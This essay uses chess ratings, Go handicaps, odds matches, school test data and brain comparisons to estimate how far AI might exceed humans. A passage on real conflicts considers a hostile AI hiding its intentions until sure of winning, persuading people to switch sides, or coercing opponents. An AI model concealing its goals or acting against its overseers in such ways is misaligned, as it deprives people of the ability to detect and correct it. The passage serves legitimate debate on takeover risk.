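The lead looks much smaller when measured in stones. Ke Jie lost to Tencent's program Fine Art in 2018 with two handicap stones, so the best programs are at least two stones ahead of the best humans. Two or three stones is a small addition to a human range of 36 or more, whereas seven steps of 200 points would be a large addition in chess. The two measures differ because stones measure how big an advantage a player can give away, while ratings measure how reliably the better player wins. A program that wins nearly every game by half a point can have a very high rating and only a small lead in stones. A stone is also worth more Elo points between strong players than between beginners, because beginners can lose its value many times over in one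 game.

Open-source Go programs, of which KataGo is the best known, have long been able to play above the professional level on a home computer. Their developers rate successive versions mostly against one another, so these ratings belong to yet another pool and can't be compared directly with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.

### How much room is left before perfect play

Chess and Go have a known upper limit on skill, which general intelligence may lack. Neither game has luck or hidden information, so with perfect play every position is a win, a loss or (in chess) a draw. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens that result.

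In course notes at the University at Buffalo, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, estimates the rating of perfect play. He assumes that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. By the Elo formula, the highest possible rating would then be at most about 200 points above Stockfish's, in the 3,800s. Regan considers 3,500 to 4,000 a reasonable range for perfect play. The estimate depends on the 25 percent, which nobody can measure. If Stockfish scored only 5 percent, the limit would be 512 points above its rating, and if it scored 1 percent, about 800.

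If Regan's range is right, the familiar idea of a machine as far above the best human as the best human is above a beginner can't apply to chess. Measured from Carlsen's record, such a machine would need a rating of 4,964, about a thousand points higher than perfect play. Chess does leave some room above the best human, and engines have already used three or more steps of it.

Any estimate of the highest possible rating depends on the rating list. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses Frederic Friedel's estimate that an essentially unbeatable machine would be rated roughly 4,000 on the human scale. In September 2026, 16 engines on the CCRL list for Fischer Random were already rated above 4,000. Those ratings come from a different game and a different pool, so they don't refute Friedel, but they show that a rating of 4,000 means little unless the list is specified. Another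 way to estimate the limit is to extend the line relating rating to move quality until it reaches zero error. That line bends outside the range of ordinary players, so there is no good reason to trust it a thousand points further up.

Perfect play also does not guarantee the highest possible rating. A perfect player that chose at random among moves that keep the draw would never lose, but it might draw with opponents whom Stockfish would beat by steering them into difficult positions. Its rating would depend on its opponents.

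Positions whose best play is known give more direct evidence. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) discussed this standard for AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess ending with six pieces or fewer, and an engine can look it up in tables. In *Useful data*, a collection of tests from the Stockfish project, these tables added about 15 points to versions from before 2020, 2.7 points to version 15, and nothing measurable to version 17.1 in 50,000 games. Stockfish now plays these endings well enough by itself that perfect knowledge no longer changes its results, but this is little evidence of how well it plays the far more complicated positions that come before them.

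In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, the enthusiast Uski declared chess solved after playing two versions of Stockfish against each other for 100 games. With a minute each plus a little per move, 98 percent of the games were draws, and with twice the time all of them were. A reply pointed out that draws between engines don't strictly prove that perfect play leads to a draw. Two versions of one program may also share weaknesses that neither can exploit. Rebel 13's *time odds matches* found that Stockfish 14 and a rival engine, given about one second per move, played at a rating of around 3,550 but could still lose by a significant margin to opponents given three seconds. The site took this as a sign that engines had plenty of room for improvement. Those matches date from 2021, and Stockfish's rating in short games on Computer Chess Index has since risen by about 140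 points.

Estimates for Go are rougher. Professionals used to guess that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect opponent. If they were right, programs have covered at least half the distance between professionals and perfect play, but those professionals had never seen play better than their own. Perfect play has been proven only on tiny boards. Erik van der Werf's program solved Go on a 5×5 board in 2002, and the standard board is 19×19.

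### What more computation buys

A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead can mean examining up to 30 times as many positions, although good programs skip most of them. Multiplying a computer's speed by a fixed factor therefore lets a chess engine look a fixed amount further ahead. The history of the engines fits this well. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* reports that the ratings of the strongest programs rose in nearly a straight line, from about 1,500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3,200 in 2011, while computing power grew exponentially. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that is about 75 points per doubling. This figure is too high because it attributes the gains from better programming to hardware.

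More recent engines gain less from each doubling. On Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 11 (January 2020) was 282 points stronger in very long games than in short ones. For Stockfish 18 (January 2026), the difference was 112 points.

According to Stockfish's announcement of version 17, it could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, a speedup of about 2.6 doublings. On Computer Chess Index, version 17 was 113 points stronger than version 14 in short games and 75 points stronger in very long ones, so each doubling added at most about 44 points in short games and 29 in very long ones. At those rates, a full step of 200 points takes at least 24 times as much computation in short games and about 120 times as much in very long ones. This is a rough estimate that mixes two sources, but its direction agrees with the finding that rating gaps shrink in longer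 games. Computer chess researchers were already writing about diminishing returns from deeper search in 2001, according to the bibliography in Chess Programming Wiki's *Playing Strength*.

It is unclear whether returns diminish in chess because skill gets harder to improve or because draws hide the improvement. Hex helps to separate these explanations, because it has no draws. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and one of them always succeeds. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex by AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network learns from games against itself and guides a search through possible moves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the main result, which is that each doubling of the computation used in training added the same number of rating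 points on every size of board.

Jones compares this to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two games in three, whether the draws number two against one or two million against one million, so each doubling adds 120 points at any level of skill. Jones also found that computation in training and computation during play can replace each other at a predictable rate, so a less trained program can catch up by searching longer.

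Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, for both the amount of training and the size of the neural network. All such ratings have a weakness, because programs that play only one another may share the same faults. To check for this, they rated their programs again using only games that involved solvers, which are programs that know perfect play, weakened by different amounts. The relation between size and strength hardly changed.

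So in games without draws, while the players are still far from perfect, each doubling of computation seems to keep adding about the same amount of skill. Each equal step in skill therefore multiplies the computation needed by the same factor. At 120 points per doubling, five steps of 200 points take about 320 times the computation, and ten take about 100,000 times. The gains also have to stop, because a program that already plays a small board perfectly gains nothing from more training.

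### Cycles

Every count so far assumes that players can be placed on a single scale of skill. If A scores 75 percent against B, and B scores 75 percent against C, the Elo formula multiplies the odds, three to one each time, to get nine to one for A against C, an expected score of 90 percent. Suppose instead that C scores 75 percent against A, a weaker form of the cycle in rock, paper, scissors. Then each player scores half the points overall, and all three have the same rating. The formula predicts an even score for every pair, although one player in each pair scores 75 percent.

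Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that in the games people actually play, part of a player's strength is transitive, meaning that it works against everybody, and part is a matter of style that works only against certain opponents. The weakest strategies have little room for different styles. As skill rises, the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, grows quickly to a maximum and then shrinks again, so that near the top the result depends mostly on skill. Plotted with skill as height and the extent of the cycles as width, the game looks like a spinning top. They suggest that games have this shape because people stay interested in a game that offers both real progress and many styles along the way.

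If this is right, a single rating measures skill best among the strongest players, the range that matters most for questions about machines beyond the best human. This somewhat supports the counts in this section. But the claim is about games that people chose because they reward skill, and diplomacy or business may not follow the same pattern.

One important exception is that superhuman Go programs have lost to much weaker opponents who steered the game into positions that the programs misjudged. Such an opponent may lose to ordinary amateurs and still beat a program that beats every professional, so the results can form a cycle. Ratings from games among strong programs did not reveal this weakness because none of the programs in the pool played that way.

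## How much can greater skill make up for fewer pieces, less time or fewer players?

Elo ratings predict the score when both sides start with the same pieces and the same time to think. Claims about superintelligence usually concern less equal contests, where a machine that thinks better than anyone faces people with more money, more soldiers or greater numbers. Chess has a long record of unequal games because strong players used to give weaker ones "odds", usually by removing some of their own pieces before the game. Before Elo's system, people ranked players by the handicap they would need against the strongest players, as Gersenson (2015) recalls in *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*.

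### Odds matches between engines and strong players

In 2015 the makers of Komodo, then the top-rated engine, began a series of odds matches against grandmasters. The engine usually gave up one or two pawns or "the exchange", meaning that it started without a rook and its opponent without a knight. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) covers the best-known match, in which Hikaru Nakamura had a different advantage in each of four games. He drew twice with an extra pawn and once with the exchange, and lost when he started with three free moves. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster and co-author of Komodo, thought that Nakamura's attack in the exchange game would probably have beaten any human.

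The chess engine Komodo could not make up for a missing knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020. Smerdon blundered and lost the first game, then won five in a row. He explains in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he stopped looking for the strongest moves and tried to swap pieces and keep the position closed, which left the engine little to calculate.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, did much better in games it started with fewer pieces once volunteers trained it for them. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they had the engine play without a knight against a program that imitates strong humans, and trained a new neural network on the results. David Navara beat the old version 7–3 in March 2024, and Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost to the new one 9.5–4.5 in December (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela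 vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). By the Elo formula, the new version's result was about 280 points better. The matches were short and the players different, but they suggest that an engine's rating in even games doesn't determine how much material it can give away.

The table lists the main matches. A time of 45 + 15 means each player gets 45 minutes for the whole game plus 15 seconds for each move. The Leela engines usually moved much faster than that.

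| Year | Engine | Opponent | Engine's handicap | Time | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Komodo | Petr Neuman | two pawns, then one | 45 + 15 | 2–4 |
| 2015 | Komodo | Sergei Movsesian | one pawn or the exchange | 45 + 15 | 4.5–1.5 |
| 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura | pawn, exchange or moves | 45 + 15 | 2.5–1.5 |
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | knight | rapid | 1–5 |
| 2024 | Leela, old network | David Navara | knight | mostly 3 + 2 | 3–7 |
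| 2024 | Leela | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15 + 10 | 15–3 |
| 2024 | Leela | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3 + 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Leela | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 + 30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Leela | Danny Gormally | rook | 5 + 3 | 29–1 |
| 2025 | Leela | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Leela | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 + 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Leela | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | rook | 90 + 30 | 22–9 |
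| 2026 | Leela | Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3 + 1 | 14–20 |

Kaufman reported the results against Benjamin and Gormally in his reply to M ANSARI in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and those against Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Most of this evidence comes mainly from Kaufman, who runs the Leela odds engines on his home computers. Many of the games are public, so others can check the moves, but the estimates based on them are his own.

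Xiong's match was part of a prize challenge. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several other grandmasters tried it, but he was the only player to finish ahead. Strong players took more than 70 moves on average to beat the engine, even though it had given up a queen for a knight.

### What a rating gap is worth in pieces

The Elo formula can be used to estimate from these scores how many rating points each handicap was worth. Komodo was rated 581 points above Nakamura, so his expected score in four even games was about 0.14. He scored 1.5, which corresponds to a gap of only 89 points, so his handicaps were worth about 490 points on average. Smerdon was rated 900 points below Komodo and scored 5 out of 6, the expected result for a player rated 280 points above it, so the knight was worth nearly 1,200 points. Gersenson's list has similar values: 450 for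 the pawn next to the king, 500 for the exchange, 1,100 for a knight, 1,400 for a rook and 2,000 for a queen.

These prices apply only to strong players. Kaufman, whom the blogger titotal quotes in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated which players would be evenly matched if the stronger one played without a knight:

| Stronger player | Weaker player | Gap that a knight offsets |
|---|---|---|
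| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 |

Among eight-year-olds, he thought, the knight might be worth only 50 rating points, because weak players often lose pieces by accident. Near the top it is worth far more. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in long games the engine would break even at knight odds against a grandmaster rated about 2,600, and at rook odds against a player rated about 2,400. If the engine's strength in even games is about 3,600, a knight at that level offsets a gap of about 1,000 points and a rook about 1,200.

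We can use the knight as a unit of skill in chess, as Go players use the handicap stone. On Kaufman's figures, a player rated 2,400 is four knights stronger than one rated 900, and Carlsen's record of 2,882 is perhaps half a knight higher still. An engine rated 3,600 would be about 0.7 of a knight above the record. The best engine's lead therefore looks small beside the human range when measured in knights, as the best Go programs' lead does in stones. These estimates are rough, because Kaufman had quick games between people in mind and nobody has tested Carlsen at knight odds in a long match.

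A skilled player makes up for missing material by using the opponent's mistakes, so the more mistakes the opponent makes, the more material a given lead in skill can offset. Against an opponent who made none, no amount of skill would recover a lost knight. In the Jerusalem event, where Leela played without a rook, every human who won had a Stockfish accuracy score of at least 97 percent, and some who scored 90 to 92 percent lost. Leela won by keeping the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something.

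### Less time to think

People make more mistakes when they are short of time. The Leela Chess Zero project compared its engine's rook-odds results at two speeds. In long games the engine performed at 2,321, below the usual rating of an international master, the title below grandmaster. In games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, against players from the world's top 50, it performed at 2,909, above Carlsen's record rating. Standard estimates suggest that humans usually play about 500 points worse at the faster speed, which accounts for most of the gap of nearly 600. Part of the gap may also come from the difference in opponents, because the engine's performance tended to rise with their strength.

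The rating a human needs to break even against a machine varies most at queen odds. In the spring of 2025, a human with an extra queen needed a rating of about 2,150 to 2,200 in ten-minute games, 2,350 in games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, and about 2,550 in games of one minute plus one second a move. Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, could only draw a bullet match, in which each player has about a minute. A machine's lead over the best humans can therefore be worth less than a knight or close to a queen, depending on how much time the players have.

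In *Komodo vs. Movsesian*, Kaufman also tested thinking time against material in computer games. The side that was behind by the exchange had 30 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and the other side had one minute plus one second. The side with more material still won three games, lost one and drew eight, a lead of 58 points. Kaufman valued the exchange at around 500 points, so thirty times as much thinking time was worth about 440, or 90 points for each doubling. These estimates are uncertain, since he valued the pawn next to the king at around 650 points, well above Gersenson's 450.

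Correspondence chess allows days for each move, and its international federation lets players use engines. Nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. With a strong engine and enough time, a player hardly ever makes a losing mistake, so a more skilled opponent rarely has one to exploit.

### One strong player against many

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against the World, a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Each side had a day for each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

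The World was much better organised than a simple vote. Microsoft, which hosted the game, hired four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves. Voters discussed the position on a public message board, and one of the four, Irina Krush, drew much of the analysis together. Her suggestion on the tenth move was new to chess and led to a complicated position in which Kasparov had no easy advantage. This organisation sometimes broke down. Near the end, a recommendation from Krush arrived too late to guide the vote, and participants argued about rigged ballots. Kasparov could also read the World's discussion, while his own plans stayed private.

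In 1996 Anatoly Karpov easily beat a world team that voted without this kind of coordination. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen could only draw with about 143,000 people in a game of Fischer Random. These three games suggest that a large group of mostly weak players can play far above its average level if it has good advisers and time to use their advice, but they are too few to show how a crowd's strength grows with its size.

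Greater skill can also make up for much of the disadvantage of playing several opponents at once. According to Gersenson, Kasparov heavily defeated national teams in simultaneous games played with clocks. In Jerusalem, one Leela engine running on a single graphics card played up to 12 opponents at a time.

Extra people on a chess team can help choose a move, but they don't give the team more moves, whereas an army or a company can do more at once when it has more people. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before they won one. He may well be right, but if the grandmasters could use engines, most of the games would probably be draws.

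### From handicap games to real conflicts

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humans facing a far more intelligent machine to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. The amateur can't predict which move will decide the game but can be confident of losing. In reply, titotal said that an amateur could beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish, with a large enough handicap. With an estimated rating of about 1,100, he won nine games out of ten against Stockfish 14 when it played without a queen, about half when it played without its bishops, and about one in 50 when it played without a rook. He argued that people may have a similar advantage in resources over a hostile AI if they discover it early, because it will still depend on them for electricity and computers.

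The later engines weaken this evidence. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it has lost a queen it has little reason to set traps for an amateur. Leela's queen-odds version is trained to set them. Even in ten-minute games, a player of titotal's strength would need about 1,000 more rating points to break even against it. The forum essay made a similar mistake. It subtracted 2,000 points for a missing queen from AlphaZero's 3,500 and concluded that a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush it. That is probably still true in long games, but in games of one minute plus a second a move, the trained engine would be about level with the grandmaster.

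Titotal's general point still holds, since a large enough handicap will always outweigh skill. The dispute is about how large that handicap would have to be in a conflict outside chess, and chess games can't settle it because nobody knows how many soldiers or data centres correspond to a queen.

Supporters of the chess comparison also have an argument that doesn't depend on handicaps. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI could win a conflict with people without being better than them at everything. Stockfish beats every human, even though it evaluates as winning some blocked positions that a beginner can see are drawn. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a blind spot matters more when opponents can steer towards it. Smerdon did something like this by closing the position in every game he could, and weak Go players have beaten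 superhuman programs by exploiting blind spots.

Chess is an unreliable guide to real conflicts because both players see the whole board, neither can change the rules, and an engine can practise as much as its developers like.

**Perfect information** is rare in war, business and politics. Titotal accepts that secrecy and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, and one reader replied that a capable AI would not reveal a conflict until it was sure of winning. By contrast, the human in an odds match knows from the first move who the opponent is and how much extra material there is. But missing information also makes plans harder to carry out and prevents a machine from calculating everything.

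**Fixed rules** prevent a chess player from recruiting the opponent's pieces, inventing new ones or making two moves in a row. Outside chess, a skilled party can persuade people to change sides, and a fast one can act many times before the other responds. This suggests that chess understates the value of skill. A comment on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* points out that a losing player who tips over the board forfeits, unless that player can also coerce the opponent or the judges. But the less skilled side can break the rules too, for example by switching off the power, and the essay stresses that no amount of intelligence removes the need for energy, materials and transport.

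In a reply to that essay, Clancy suggested that chess may have too few possible strategies for a superior mind to find radically new ones, and that Go might be a better test. The Go programs' small lead in stones suggests otherwise, but professionals did learn new openings and ideas from the programs.

**Unlimited practice** is probably the condition that real conflicts are least likely to meet. The Leela odds engines became strong by training against imitations of strong human players, and had played more than a million games against people by December 2025. A general or a company can't replay the same war or takeover a million times, and no program yet imitates governments as well as chess programs imitate chess players. An AI that could build such an imitation would recover part of the advantage of practice. Practice also helps the humans. Smerdon won every game after his first, and Xiong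 won the prize after a losing record on his first day against the engine.

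## How large are the steps in ability as children grow up?

Odds matches compare trained players of a single game. The gap between a child and an adult covers far more abilities, and every adult has crossed it. Two of the best-known statements about future AI rely on that gap.

### Two comparisons with children

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared three of the company's language models to children at different school stages, an analogy he called "highly imperfect". GPT-2 (2019) was like a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-3 (2020) was like an elementary-school pupil, able to write basic poetry and do very simple arithmetic. GPT-4 (2023) was like a smart high-school student because it outscored the vast majority of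 high-school students on standard exams. The models had gone "from ~preschooler to ~smart high-schooler abilities in 4 years", about three times as fast as a child develops.

He then used it to forecast another jump of the same size, probably to models that outperform people with PhDs and the best experts in a field. He based this on his estimate that effective compute had grown between 30,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and would grow about 100,000-fold again by the end of 2027. He also expected developers to give models tools and more time to think, which would let them use abilities they already had.

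The forecast's deadline, the end of 2027, has not yet passed. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the blog post *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* called the launch uneventful and argued that AI still lacked something, though the author could not say what. That judgement is more than a year old and came before GPT-6, so it is weak evidence of where AI will be at the deadline. At that point, people will be able to check whether AI can do the work of an AI researcher, as forecast. It will be much harder to check whether the jump was as large as the previous one, because there is no school stage beyond the best experts.

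A critique in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, calls matching GPT-4 to a bright high-school student the first leap of faith in Aschenbrenner's argument. Matching GPT-2 to a preschooler is no better. GPT-2 wrote a shaky paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler could do, but many preschoolers can count to five more reliably than it could. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 was much better than smart high-school students at some tasks and unable to do others.

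Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his early work on AI, uses a younger child in his comparison. "Imagine you were in charge of a playground of 3-year-olds," he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, and you worked for them, according to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*. Shibu (2025) reports that he thought AI could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. In IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he compares future AI to a mother, who is more capable than her child but wants to protect it. Hinton's point is about control, and he gives no figure for the size of the gap. School and ability tests do give figures, at least from about age five.

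### What school tests record

In *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007) collected results from seven reading tests and six mathematics tests that publishers had given to national samples of American pupils. For each pair of neighbouring grades, they subtracted the lower grade's average score from the higher one's and divided by the SD of pupils' scores. The table gives the averages of these results, along with science figures that the team published a year later. American children finish kindergarten at about six and grade 12 at about 18.

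| From the end of | Reading (SDs) | Mathematics (SDs) | Science (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 | 1.14 | no data |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| Grade 2 to 3 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Grade 4 to 5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Grade 6 to 7 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Grade 7 to 8 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
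| Grade 8 to 9 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Grade 9 to 10 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Grade 10 to 11 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Added together, the yearly gains put an average 18-year-old about 5.3 standard deviations (SDs) above an average six-year-old in reading and 5.8 in mathematics. In reading, the first three of those years add 3.1 SDs and the last three add 0.44.

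Gains measured in SDs could shrink because pupils' average scores rise more slowly or because their scores spread out. In *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008) found that the spread hardly changes from grade to grade, so the gains must shrink because the averages rise more slowly. Gains decline similarly on all seven reading tests, but the results differ in the later years. Between grades 10 and 11, one test shows a gain of 0.42 SDs and another a loss of 0.06 SDs.

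These figures compare different children in different grades, which could mislead if weaker students leave school. The team therefore also followed the same pupils from year to year in two large urban districts. The two methods usually gave similar results, except between grades 9 and 10, when many students drop out. In one district, comparing different students showed a gain of 0.36 SDs, but students tested in both years had gained only 0.08. Scammacca, Fall and Roberts (2015) found in *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile* that yearly gains also shrink among the bottom quarter of students.

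Because growth slows so much, the same gap in SDs can represent very different amounts of schooling. In grade 12, students from families poor enough to qualify for subsidised lunches score 0.45 SDs below other students in reading. An average pupil gains that much in less than four months of grade 1, but takes the last three years of high school to gain it again. Lee, Finn and Liu translate test differences into years or months of schooling, which are easier for parents and teachers to understand. "Three times the pace of child development" is ambiguous because the pace depends on the child's age. An AI would gain about 3 SDs in reading in a year at three times the pace of a six-year-old, but less than 0.5 SDs at three times the pace of a 15-year-old.

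### Putting a six-year-old and an adult on one scale

A six-year-old and an adult cannot sensibly take the same test, since one would fail nearly every question or the other would pass nearly all of them. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that makes it possible to compare them anyway. It assumes that the chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the person's ability, θ, minus the question's difficulty, b:

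P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. It is 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent when it is two units above, and 27 percent when it is one unit below. This is the Elo formula with a question in place of the opponent, where the question's difficulty is fixed and there are no draws. One unit equals 174 Elo points.

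The model makes differences in ability independent of the questions used. The odds of success are e^(θ − b), so when one person's odds on a question are divided by another's, the question's difficulty b cancels out and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A person who is one unit ahead therefore has 2.7 times the other's odds on every question. Six-year-olds and eight-year-olds can answer some of the same questions, eight-year-olds and eleven-year-olds can share others, and so on up to adults. These shared questions put all ages on one scale, much as chains of games connect a chess beginner to Magnus Carlsen.

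This gives the interval scale that IQ lacks, but only for questions that fit the model. Questions can fail to fit because some separate strong and weak performers more sharply than others, or because people can guess multiple-choice answers. Test designers deal with this partly by discarding questions that fit badly.

The Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used American set of ability tests, report results on a Rasch scale called W, which multiplies Rasch units by about 9.1 and sets the average ten-year-old at 500. Each additional 10 W points triples the odds of answering a question correctly. Someone whose score equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. The chance is 75 percent for someone 10 points higher and 90 percent for someone 20 points higher.

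The blogger Harris (2022) plotted W scores from the fourth edition of the tests by age and IQ, and found that the average between the ages of 5 and 17 closely follows the curve 547 − 473/age. That gives about 452 at five, 468 at six, 500 at ten and 519 at seventeen. The adult average is about 520, with an SD of 10.5 points. These are one blogger's fits to the publisher's data, and Harris had to correct an earlier version of the chart because the SD for five-year-olds was too low.

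On these figures, an average adult is 52 points above an average six-year-old, or 4.9 adult SDs. That is close to the gap in the school tests, which use different questions and different samples. It is also larger than the 42 points between adults with IQs of 70 and 130. An average five-year-old is 68 points below the adult average. The curve does not extend to Hinton's three-year-olds, who would presumably score lower still.

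By coincidence, one adult SD on the W scale equals almost exactly 200 Elo points, so the gap between a six-year-old and an adult is about five of the 200-point steps used earlier for chess. A chess beginner is about ten such steps below Carlsen's record rating. This compares odds, not how hard it is to grow up or to become world champion.

If adult scores followed the bell curve far enough, about one person in 2 million, or a few thousand people alive today, would be as far above the average adult as the average adult is above a six-year-old. So a step as large as the one from six to adulthood may exist between an average adult and the most able ones. The step that matters for superintelligence starts from the best adult, and there is no one above that level to test.

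### What the comparison gets right

A large gap on a Rasch scale can make a task easy for one person and almost impossible for another. If a six-year-old answers a question correctly 5 percent of the time, an average adult gets it right about 94 percent of the time. As with the four solvers earlier, the gap grows much wider if a job needs several right answers in a row. This supports Hinton's use of the comparison. A step of about five SDs can separate people who can run a household from people who can't, even though they have the same kind of brain. If a machine were that far above us at planning and persuasion, it could probably easily do many things that no person could do at all.

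### Where it misleads

Children gain knowledge and mature at the same time, and test scores reflect both. Hill and colleagues attribute each yearly gain to a "year of life", which includes lessons, learning and maturation outside school, and forgetting over the summer. Psychologists have tried to separate these influences. In *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline*, McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues used scores from 1,200 people on an earlier edition of the Woodcock-Johnson tests to examine a theory that distinguishes fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills).

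The distinction matters for AI because language models train on a large part of the internet and acquire far more knowledge than any adult, while their reasoning may still be weak. No single age describes both. A single age can also fail to describe a person's abilities. On Harris's chart, an eight-year-old who is three standard deviations above the average for that age scores about the same as an average adult, but that child would not be ready to run a company.

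The content of the tests also changes with age. Early reading tests mostly cover word recognition, while later ones require students to work out what a difficult passage implies. Putting both on one scale assumes that they measure the same ability. Bloom and colleagues did not investigate whether a point on their scales means the same at every age, and they warned that broad tests may contain too little advanced material to detect growth in the upper grades. The gain of 0.01 SDs in grade 12 mathematics is hard to believe as a measure of learning, since many students spend that year on calculus or statistics. At least part of the decline in the table therefore probably comes from the tests.

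The most serious problem is that children's growth levels off within the adult range. Between the ages of five and ten, the average child gains about 9.5 W points a year. If that rate continued, the average 20-year-old would score about 594. The actual average is 520, and even the best of 8 billion adults would score only about 586 if the bell curve held that far. Children grow to a level that billions of adults have already reached, so their growth is no evidence that a step beyond the best adults is possible. The levelling off also doesn't show that AI will slow down at the same level, because whatever ends a child's growth need not affect a machine.

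This makes it hard to say what Aschenbrenner's second jump of "the same size" would mean. Measured in years, a 16-year-old who develops at three times the normal pace for four years reaches the level of a 28-year-old, a gain of only about 3 W points. Measured in SDs, the second jump is much larger. If the smart high-school student reads 2 SDs above the average school-leaver, the first jump, starting from the end of kindergarten, is about 7.3 SDs. A second jump of that size would end 9.3 SDs above the average, about 3 SDs beyond the best of 8 billion people.

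Aschenbrenner's own conclusion, that there would be models better than the best experts, lies somewhere between the two. It doesn't depend on the growth curve, because he extended the trend in effective compute and used school stages to describe the result.

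## What does the gap between humans and other animals show?

In the few million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, our lineage gained abilities that no animal had had before, whereas a growing child gains abilities that adults already have. Chimpanzees are also a better comparison than Chalmers's mouse, because their brains are similar enough to ours for us to ask how much had to change to produce those abilities.

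People who use this step to predict the future of AI usually argue as follows:

Premise 1: Human and chimpanzee brains have the same basic design, and ours is only about three times as large.

Premise 2: People can do things that no chimpanzee will ever do, such as prove a theorem or land on the Moon.

First conclusion: A modest change in the design or scale of a mind can produce a very large step in skill.

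Premise 3: Another change of that kind is possible in AI that has reached the human level.

Second conclusion: AI could come to stand as far above people as people stand above chimpanzees.

Nobody disputes Premise 2, but the Moon landing took the work of some 400,000 people on the Apollo programme, who used knowledge that others had collected over centuries. The first conclusion follows only if the difference in achievement comes mainly from the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain.

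### How different the brains are

Estimates of the difference in brain size vary. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex, the part most involved in planning, at six times.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain*. Neuroscientists who count cells find little else unusual about it. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that the human brain's mass, and the share of its neurons in the cerebral cortex, are what one would expect of a primate with that many neurons, which is why it is described as a scaled-up primate brain. Primates fit more neurons into a given volume than most mammals do, so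 a large primate brain contains an exceptional number of them.

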